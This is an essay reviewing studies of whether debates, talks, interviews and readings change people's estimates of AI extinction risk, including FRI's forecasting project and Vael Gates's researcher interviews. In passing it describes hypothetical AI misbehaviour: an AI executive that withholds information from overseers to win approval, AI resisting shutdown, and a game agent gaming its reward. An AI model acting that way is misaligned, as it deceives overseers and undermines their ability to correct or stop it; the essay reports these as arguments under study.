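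Much of the movement on the concerned side had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public were starting to react to AI after GPT-4's recent release. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a public statement by leading figures, presumably the one-sentence statement on extinction published in the project's last days. A fourth moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, which hardly suggests less worry. A fifth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and the sixth gave no reason. The project had no control group, so FRI can't say how far the same people would have moved by just reading the news for eight weeks. One of the three who cited politics had been thinking harder about AI regulation, possibly because of the project.

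Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations report more change than this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects. Asked whether the work had shifted beliefs, about 34% described a shift, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. All 29 had completed their projects, so the sample excludes collaborations that broke down. These scholars also usually had new experimental results to consider, while FRI's participants had only one another's arguments and the news, and most of their forecasts could not be checked until 2030.

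Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025, two and a half years after the participants gave their final estimates.

### How FRI scored a crux

FRI also wanted to know what would change people's minds later. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions about events by 2030 and asked participants to spend about ten minutes on each. Participants spent about an hour each on four further questions, some of which were fuller versions of the earlier ones.

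One of these four concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Would METR or a similar group conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory? A concerned participant with the alias Yael gave this a 31.5% chance. She put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 22.9% overall, and at 30.5% if METR reached that conclusion. (The alias is FRI's, and so is no guide to whether Yael is a woman.) Her estimate for the case in which METR does not reach it follows from the other three numbers:

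(22.9% − 0.315 × 30.5%) / 0.685 ≈ 19.4%

Learning the answer would therefore raise her estimate by 7.6 points or lower it by 3.5. The average size of the change, weighted by how likely she thought each answer was, is 4.8 points.

FRI's score, the "value of information", follows the same idea on a logarithmic scale, because Rosenberg and colleagues consider a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. A person's uncertainty about an event with probability p is

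H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero for someone who is certain and highest at 50%. The value of a question is the amount by which its answer should reduce the uncertainty on average:

H(22.9%) − [0.315 × H(30.5%) + 0.685 × H(19.4%)]

A crystal ball that revealed whether AI would cause a catastrophe would remove all of Yael's uncertainty. The METR question is worth about 1.35% as much as the crystal ball, calculated by dividing the question's value by H(22.9%). The median score in the concerned group was also about 1.35%.

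The logarithmic scale makes the cruxes look weaker than they would in percentage points. The crystal ball would move Yael's estimate by an average of 35 points, and 4.8 points is about 14% of that. A question can score 1% on the logarithmic scale and still shift someone's stated risk by several percentage points.

### How much of the gap the best cruxes explained

To see whether a question would bring two people's estimates closer together, FRI compared the current gap between them with the gap expected once both people knew the answer. For the METR question, the median of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and would raise this to only 0.22% if dangerous abilities were found and lower it to 0.196% if they were not.

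Yael and Blake started 22.7 points apart. They would be about 30.3 points apart if METR found the abilities and 19.2 points apart if it did not. FRI combined their forecasts into a 22% probability that METR would find the abilities, which makes the expected distance about 21.7 points. Learning METR's answer should therefore narrow the gap by about one point on average. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at about 5%, or 1.2 points, apparently because they calculated it on the logarithmic scale.

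Based on her own forecast, Yael should not expect to move closer to Blake. Her two possible future estimates, weighted by the probability she gives the METR finding, average 22.9%, which is her starting estimate. Tabarrok applied the same principle to debate audiences. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks the alarming result is less likely than Yael does.

This crux was still the best at reducing disagreement. Counting its quick and longer versions together, it was the top question for 49 of the 121 pairs, while the runner-up was the top question for seven. The median concerned participant gave the finding a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%. Since both groups thought it unlikely, most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned group becoming less worried if 2030 passes without the finding.

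A much better crux is possible in principle. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people who put the risk of extinction at 1% and 40%. Both think that extinction is very likely if there is explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if there isn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so finding out would remove 99% of their disagreement. FRI's real participants disagreed both about whether explosive growth would happen and about what it would mean. The sceptics' median probability of world growth above 15% in some year before 2070 was 2%, and the concerned group's was 43%. Ten participants thought this growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. Some would take it as evidence of dangerously powerful AI, and others as evidence that people had managed to control powerful AI.

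Winning an argument about any of six questions would not have changed the median participant's estimate of extinction risk in either group. People often argue in public about these questions, which included whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030, whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release, and whether AI risk would divide Democrats from Republicans.

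On each participant's highest-scoring question, the median score was 5.3% of the maximum possible in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. These figures are probably slightly too high. Participants made dozens of ten-minute guesses, some of which would look informative by chance, and picking the highest score favours those. FRI also asked about only one event at a time, so we don't know how far a sceptic would move after several surprises in a row.

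In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find better questions about AI. Eight superforecasters then rated the questions. The new questions about 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative to them as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. But the best question in the comparison, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet a feeble response, scored only 6.3% of the maximum.

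### Why the estimates barely moved

Misunderstanding seems to have played only a small part in the disagreement. At the end of the project, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. The concerned participants listed the same points as the sceptics' best arguments. The sceptics could also explain why the concerned participants thought alignment was hard and why competition might make AI companies careless.

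A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics did not mention the argument that survival, too, requires many things to go right, which is the direct reply to their own main argument. Someone who takes survival as the default multiplies the probabilities of the steps that lead to extinction and gets a small number, while someone who takes disaster as the default does the same for the steps that lead to safety. However, Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant making this argument. A bigger weakness of the test is that the researchers judged for themselves whether the summaries matched, without asking participants whether the other group had understood them. Some participants complained that it had not.

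The researchers' second explanation is that the groups have different long-term expectations. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (sceptics gave this a 90% chance, the concerned group 88%). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

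FRI also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a steep fall in human well-being. The two groups nearly agreed on how likely these outcomes were over the next thousand years.

| When a bad outcome first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
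| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The two groups agree less than the last row suggests. For the period before 2100, the sceptics were mostly thinking of disasters short of extinction. Their median probabilities of extinction were 0.02% from deliberate killing by an AI, 0.01% from accidental killing by an AI and 0.03% from human misuse, compared with the concerned group's 12%, 3% and 0.5%. The sceptics gave a higher probability to a large fall in well-being through misuse, at 4% against 2%. So the groups agree fairly well that AI may do great harm at some point, but they disagree about when and about whether it will kill everyone. This breakdown describes the disagreement better than a single number does, but it doesn't explain why eight weeks of argument failed to reduce it.

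Different standards of evidence explain more of the disagreement. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous. Their answers about cruxes fit this. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution that should work in theory, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would stay at 0.1%. If AI killed people in two separate incidents, the second worse than the first, the median sceptic would rise to 1.3%. McCaslin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small sample, where superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harms and experts also valued questions about alignment.

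Neither project can show that being a forecaster makes someone think this way, because almost all the sceptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were experts. One reader of FRI's summary thought the difference came from the positions themselves, since a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it would happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the excuse for making them. He thought supporters of such an argument should trust it less if it fails to persuade a group of smart people with good track records. He also suspected the concerned group of bias, because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas the superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates from 0.1% to 2%.

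That last point is fair, but the argument from track records depends on skill at short forecasts carrying over to long ones. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on human forecasting covers periods of two years or less. In one large forecasting competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Forecasters on such questions find out when they are wrong and can adjust their methods, but nobody gets that feedback about extinction. One sceptic said that long-term forecasts of this kind were very unreliable, and participants on both sides stressed how uncertain they were.

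Distrust of long arguments can't by itself produce an estimate of 0.1%, however. The sceptics also relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group had a different precedent, the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both sides reasoned from history but disagreed about which part of it AI resembles. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that the sceptics saw the world as more resilient, and that the groups differed on how well humanity can coordinate to regulate AI.

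Trust in people mattered as well as trust in kinds of evidence. For each group, the most informative question about events by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Ngo, halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if their current views weren't convincing, a change in those views might not be either. In expectation, this question would push the groups further apart. The concerned group, by contrast, would pay some attention if superforecasters became more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would follow their peers mainly because a change of mind by someone they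 trust suggests there is new information, though they admit that conformity could also contribute.

The sceptics' forecasts also leave little room for movement mathematically, because a low estimate implies that one will probably not be persuaded later. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently give themselves more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%, since a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

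The groups disagreed less about what should follow from their estimates than about the estimates themselves. One sceptic wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the group broadly agreed that even a 0.1% to 1% risk was frighteningly high and that the problem was serious and neglected. Another said during the project that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. In an audience vote on whether AI is an existential threat, some of these sceptics might have voted the same way as the people they had argued with for eight weeks.

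### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By the middle of 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with the 2022 forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
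|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' figure for the Olympiad is close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky. The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Under the scoring rule that Christiano used, each outcome would earn the experts one to two bits of credit. It would be wrong to add these up as separate successes, because all four reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models.

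Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts expected faster technological change in both AI and climate technology, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, but the experts were further off. For example, they forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters said $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual did no better than a simple rule that nothing will change or that current trends will continue. Many long-range sceptics would recognise this baseline, which the Forecasting Research Institute tested on questions that often concerned unlikely events or slow trends.

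FRI also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts on these short-term questions, which undercuts the claim that the experts should have deferred to them because of their record. The correlations also give no general reason to trust the people who feared extinction most.

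The superforecasters should have listened more to the experts in 2022 about the pace of AI. Whether this should also have raised their estimate of extinction depends on how much of their scepticism rested on slow progress. The sceptics of 2023 apparently did not rely much on slow progress. Questions about whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030 or write code had no informational value for the median sceptic. The sceptics already gave a 90% chance of very powerful AI by 2100, and they doubted what goals it would have, how soon it would gain control, and whether it could kill everyone. A surprising medal in mathematics does not resolve those doubts, but a sceptic who has underestimated AI on four measures in a row has some reason to be less confident about the other timings too, including the four centuries between 2045 and 2450.

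## Talks and interviews without an opponent

In two studies, people heard a spoken case for AI risk with nobody assigned to argue the other side, whereas FRI's participants spent eight weeks arguing with committed opponents. One study surveyed the audience of a public talk at Harvard in 2026, and the other interviewed AI researchers by video in 2022.

### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at the Harvard Science Center about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, reports that he began by imagining mad scientists who claim to be breeding incredibly intelligent "razor crabs" and plan to let them control factories and weapons. People might laugh at first, he said, but they should probably start to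 worry once the scientists make some progress.

The talk lasted about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections beforehand from colleagues and from people in AI safety. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because learning from human writing may help them interpret human goals better. But Kestin was moderating, and nobody on stage tried to win the audience over to the opposite view, whereas LeCun and Mitchell had done so in Toronto.

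*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience answered an anonymous survey before and after the event. The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. About 180 people attended, of whom 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second. Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 people who completed both.

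The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. These averages use the midpoint of each range, so an answer of 20–40% counted as 30%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 gave the same answer twice.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
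| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

The four groups in the table account for only 28 of the 29 increases, so the remaining person, who had heard nothing about the subject before, must have moved up.

People who knew little changed their answers more often, but not by larger amounts. The nine who moved up rose by about 20 points each, roughly one step on the scale. In the moderately familiar group, the average rose by 10 points even though three people moved down, so the twelve who moved up must have risen by more than 25 points on average. The larger drop in average change is between the moderately familiar group and people who had heard a great deal.

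### How strong the evidence is

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise. To get this, they compared two hypotheses about the 35 people who changed their answers. On the first, up and down were equally likely. On the second, the chance of moving up was 29 in 35, the proportion that best fits the data:

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ / (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,700

The result makes it very unlikely that people changed their answers at random. It doesn't show why their answers moved up, because the ratio would be just as large if all 29 had wanted to please the speaker.

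For the ten self-described experts, the same method gives a ratio of 4 to 1, the same as for tossing a coin twice and seeing two heads. Kestin and Soares call this result tentative, but suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with objections such as the one about language models. Two people each moving down by about one step is weak evidence for that explanation. The ten may also not have been experts on AI, since they chose "expert level" when asked how much they had heard or read about arguments that AI could pose an existential risk.

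The pattern among the other groups is stronger, but Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just heard several surprising arguments might have rated their earlier familiarity as low, and people who had learned nothing new might have rated theirs as high, which could explain part of the pattern. Asking at the start would have avoided this.

In the paper's abstract, the median estimate rises from 50% to 70%. This makes the change sound larger than it was, since 61% of people did not change their answer. With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer in order of size, and when answers come in wide ranges, one person moving above 60% can be enough to shift it to the next range. The average is a better guide, but the ranges distort it too. A person who went from 39% to 41% counts as rising by 20 points, while one who went from 41% to 59% counts as not moving.

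The underdog effect can't explain the rise, because the average started almost exactly in the middle of the scale. Missing answers probably can't explain it either. Forty people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered that survey would still have been about 4.4 points. To cancel the rise, those forty people's answers would have had to fall by an average of about 14 points.

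Social pressure is harder to rule out. The speaker and the moderator wrote the study and told participants that it would compare their views before and after the event. Anonymity reduces this pressure, but people who enjoyed the talk could still guess which answer would please its organisers.

Kestin and Soares also found that people's average confidence in their estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 points among those who had known only a little. People who raised their probability tended to become more confident as well, which Kestin and Soares take as further evidence that these people had really updated their beliefs. But someone who wanted to show support for the speaker could have raised both answers. Newcomers might also feel more confident after an hour with a good speaker, whether or not he was right.

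The lack of a control group matters little over a single hour, so something about the evening very probably caused the rise. But with only two surveys, we can't separate the effect of the talk from the effect of the questions Kestin or the audience asked. A third survey after the first 13 minutes would have shown whether the objections brought people's estimates back down.

### Who came, and what they already believed

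The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026), the event listing, began with the claim that the race to build superhuman AI "has put us on the path to extinction". Before Soares spoke, the audience's median estimate was 40–60%. AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5%. They were not asked to assume that companies would be unimpeded, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

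This assumption also removed one reason for becoming less worried. The public response to AI had reassured some of FRI's concerned participants, but anyone at Harvard who found the audience's concern reassuring was supposed to ignore it when answering.

Kestin and Soares also asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Agreement rose only from 93% to 96%, since almost everyone agreed at the start, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed. Such voters might have resisted the talk more than people who chose to come, but more of them could also have been persuaded, since fewer agreed to begin with, so their overall reaction is hard to predict.

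Nobody surveyed the Harvard audience again later, but their starting estimates offer a clue about whether the effect lasts. If hearing the arguments permanently raises a newcomer's estimate by 12 points, people who had already heard a lot about them should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers. Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between familiarity and starting estimates. The effect may fade, or people who keep reading about AI risk may also come across replies from sceptics. It may also be that newcomers who go to a talk with this title are unusually worried to begin with, which would hide a lasting effect.

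### Interviews with 97 AI researchers

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, did follow up with people months later. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers one at a time. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from researchers who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. The other five came from outside recommendations. Gates (2022) said in a Stanford seminar that the interviews were on Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

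Gates emailed randomly chosen researchers without an introduction and offered to pay them. In the email, Gates asked about the benefits and risks of AI but did not mention AI safety, so these researchers, unlike the Harvard audience, had not signed up to hear about extinction. But those who accepted were not a random sample. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied, and thought that those who did were friendlier and more sociable than most, or wanted the money.

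Gates first asked when AI might be able to do all the jobs that people now do, then presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates asked people to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit while trying not to exploit anyone. In the seminar, Gates gave a real, smaller-scale example of an AI that was trained to score points in a boat-racing game and went round in circles in one corner, collecting bonuses instead of racing.

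The second argument was that such systems will have an incentive to keep people from switching them off or limiting them, the same point Russell makes with his coffee robot. The imaginary AI chief executive might notice that people keep stopping its plans. If it needs their approval for a one-page memo, it could leave out anything that would make them refuse. Gates concluded in the seminar that people may therefore get only one chance to build such an AI correctly.

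Although these interviews had no opponent, the researchers could object as soon as they doubted a step, and many did. The researchers were fairly evenly split on both arguments. According to *Interviews*, some expected ordinary AI development to solve the problem, or thought developers would catch mistakes by testing systems before release. Others replied that AI does not need to be perfectly aligned, or that humans have alignment problems too.

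Some researchers took both sides during one conversation. Of the 95 who responded to the first argument, 55 said at some point that it was valid and 58 said at some point that it was not, so at least 18 said both. These counts are rough because one person sorted most of the answers and nobody checked them all. They also don't show which opinion came last.

The answers about when AI will match people give a better idea of which way opinions moved. Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, counted 30 researchers who said at some point that this would never happen. Nine of them also estimated when it would. Gates checked four of those nine conversations, and in each of them "never" came first. At least a few researchers therefore seem to have become more open to the idea of very capable AI while they talked. That idea is an important step in the argument for existential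 risk, but someone can accept it and still expect AI to be safe.

In the later interviews, Gates also asked researchers directly whether they had changed their minds about anything. Of the 58 whose answers Gates recorded, 24 said yes, 22 said no and 12 gave an ambiguous answer. The 41% who said yes is too high an estimate for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. If the other 39 would all have said no, the figure would be 25%.

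Gates (2022), in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, compared the interviews to therapy. Gates suspected that the relationship between the two people affects how open they are to discussion, apart from how persuasive the arguments are. Gates also thought that established researchers need more of a dialogue before they can fit a new idea into what they already believe, and that being friendly, knowing the technical background and having a position at Stanford had helped. If this is right, a private conversation has an advantage over an essay or a lecture, since the speaker can respond to one person's doubts. But Gates conducted every interview, so there is no comparison with a less friendly interviewer or with a letter making the same points.

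### The follow-up after five to six months

At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 researchers to ask two yes-or-no questions about the interview and request permission to publish their transcripts. Gates did not contact the other eleven, who had already agreed to publication. They included the five recommended researchers, who had thought about alignment much more than most.

Gates received 82 replies, a high response rate. Of those who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it caused them to take a new action at work.

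Gates did not ask which beliefs had changed or in which direction. A researcher who had come to fear extinction would answer yes, and so would one who had been vaguely worried about AI and had found the arguments weaker than expected. Someone who now expected human-level AI in a century instead of never could also answer yes without becoming any more worried.

The researchers' reactions during the interviews don't show the direction either. Among those who had accepted the first argument, 45% later reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of the rest. For the second argument, the figures were 54% and 47%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

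Gates was encouraged that people who said in the interview that they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49), which suggests that the answers were not random. But people evidently counted smaller effects as lasting than they would have called a change of mind. Of the 19 people who had reported no change of mind in the interview and replied to the follow-up, seven still reported a lasting effect on their beliefs.

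Other problems make the 51% hard to interpret. The researchers were replying to the person who had interviewed them, and some may have said yes out of politeness. They also had to judge what had caused a change, which Graham and Coppock found people do badly. And AI had advanced quickly in the meantime. In the June seminar, Gates pointed to several impressive systems from April and May, including Google's language model PaLM, and noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus had brought forward their date for a weak form of general AI to 2030. A researcher who was taking AI more seriously by July might have found it hard to say how much of that was due to a conversation in February.

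The question about new actions at least concerns behaviour, and the researchers who sent notes about it mentioned things like projects and decisions. During the interviews, 13 people had said they might be interested in working on alignment. Eleven of them answered the follow-up and, oddly, none reported a new action. All 12 people who did report one had either said no to alignment research or not answered that question. Gates doubted that the interest people expressed in the interviews predicted what they would do. The 12 may also have done things that had little to do with extinction, since some interviewees took "alignment" to mean AI ethics in general.

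### Did newcomers move more?

At Harvard, people who knew less about the arguments were clearly more likely to change their estimates. Gates thought the interviews might also have affected newcomers more in the long term, but found it hard to tell. Almost all of the 12 researchers who took a new action had never heard of AI alignment, compared with 59% of all interviewees. However, having heard of AI safety or alignment was almost unrelated to whether people said they had changed their minds (correlations of −0.06 and −0.02). Gates compared many pairs of answers without correcting for the number of comparisons, so a few would look meaningful by chance.

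The two studies are compatible because they measured familiarity differently. Kestin and Soares asked how much people had heard or read about the arguments for AI risk, while Gates asked whether researchers had heard of a term. Someone who recognised "AI alignment" from a conference programme would count as familiar in Gates's data, even if they had never heard any of the arguments, such as why an AI might resist being switched off. Counting such people as familiar would make a real difference between newcomers and others look smaller than it was.

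## Written arguments for AI risk tested on readers

Nate Soares and Vael Gates could adjust what they said to the people they were talking to. A written argument is the same for every reader, so researchers can assign texts at random and compare the readers afterwards. Some have done this with arguments about AI risk, while others have only questioned the same people before and after reading, or asked which text they liked best.

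### Eleven arguments, one of them about music

The research group AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Each person first estimated the probability that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls the project "small and scrappy" and warns that nobody checked the data carefully for errors.

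In the first results, people often called an argument fairly compelling and then lowered their estimate of the risk, which baffled the pollsters. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. The pollsters eventually blamed the counterarguments they had printed under each argument. Of 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. In the largest round, which had no counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

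The evidence for the fall is stronger than the evidence for the rise. In the fall, 21 people lowered their answer and 7 raised it. If people who change their answer are equally likely to go up or down, a split at least that uneven would occur only about one time in 80. In the largest round, roughly 100 people went up and 75 went down, which would happen by chance about one time in 15. But AI Impacts included the counterarguments in some rounds and not in others, rather than assigning them at random within a single poll.

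A printed list of counterarguments is a crude substitute for a debate opponent, yet it seems to have reversed the argument's effect. In a debate, the first speaker could respond to the counterarguments. One commenter suggested printing a reply under each one, hoping to cancel the effect of merely seeing that an objection exists.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. The pollsters presented it like the others, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked ninth at raising estimates of the risk, ahead of two real arguments. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from noise. But people may have rated the decoy highly because it makes a decent case for its claim about music, without considering whether that claim shows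 AI is a threat.

Among the real arguments, those about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, for example through catastrophic tools or the speed of change, raised estimates most. Arguments about AI as a dangerous new agent, such as a second intelligent species, came next. This ranking deserves little weight. If readers were split evenly, about 45 read each argument and perhaps 16 of them changed their answer, so two or three people could move an argument several places.

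### How the answer box changes the answer

AI Impacts also varied how people entered their probability, using a text box, a slider or buttons showing ranges. People who used the slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice, so that accidental changes, such as from 30% to 31%, were counted as persuasion.

Before reading any arguments, people gave lower estimates of p(doom) when the form had buttons for probability ranges. Nathan Young, who helped write the arguments, thinks the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

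The pollsters also had to convert ranges into numbers before averaging them. They used something like the geometric mean, which turns 5–25% into √(5 × 25), or about 11%, and 1–5% into about 2%. A reader who moves from 4% to 6% therefore counts as rising by nine points, or by twelve with the midpoints that Kestin and Soares used for the Harvard talk. The choice of method could easily change the average effect, which is 1.3 points.

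Changing the questions between the two surveys can also cause problems. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people in the United States a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards the readers took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising given the packet's subject.

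The survey's questions may explain these results. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control and safety testing before and after the reading. If the later statements about control were harder to agree with, they could have hidden a real increase in worry. If the later questions about testing invited gloomier answers, confidence could have appeared to fall when nobody had changed their mind. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is the most reliable. The data fit a change in the average answer 147,324 times better than no change. Like the large ratio from Harvard, this is strong evidence that answers moved, but it doesn't measure how far.

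The other 718 readers took part in a randomised experiment about wording. They read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, and some versions made the systems sound human. One version said nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to most answers. In a single session, readers seem to respond much more to what a text claims than to human-sounding language, which critics worry exaggerates what AI can do.

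### Texts tested on AI researchers

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, ran a randomised reading experiment on AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 took part. Each rated nine statements from 1 to 5, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", then read a short text and rated them again. Only 87 people got as far as the questions after the reading. The survey software assigned one of four texts:

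- *Of Myths and Moonshine*, in which Stuart Russell explains the alignment problem. Readers found this the most plausible and convincing of the four.
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy's influential warning about new technologies, most of which are not AI.
- *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a vivid scenario set in the near future. Field chose it for its emotional force.
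- A WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI. It mentions neither existential risk nor human-level AI and served as the baseline.

None of the texts changed beliefs by a statistically significant amount, though people became slightly less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. Aschenbrenner's scenario and the WIRED article drew similar responses. Some readers disliked forecasts that extend a trend line, and one complained that the text they were given would "extrapolate naively from a graph".

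The experiment was too small to test Field's suggestion that experts have robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. About 22 people read each text. If the change in a person's rating typically varies by about 0.8 points, the average changes for two texts would have to differ by nearly half a point on the five-point scale to reach significance. Much larger experiments on the public have found effects of about a quarter of a point. Agreement with some statements also had limited room to rise, since 77% of the experts agreed beforehand that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

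Field's other explanation is that sceptics don't know the safety literature. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) at least fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn these terms. Field also recruited most of his safety researchers from an AI safety fellowship. They know the terms and are worried, so including them would by itself produce some of the correlation. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well, so he overstates the experts' ignorance.

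An older pilot study compared more texts but did not measure beliefs. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked about 28 researchers, chosen at random from those with papers at machine learning conferences, to rate eight readings and talks from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Jacob Steinhardt's *More is Different for AI* came first, then a talk by Gates about interviews with AI researchers, then an essay by Sam Bowman. Introductions to AI risk by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith took the last three places, although they were popular among people already worried about AI. The researchers wanted empirical evidence and wanted to hear from other AI researchers. They disliked philosophy, speculation and appeals to fear.

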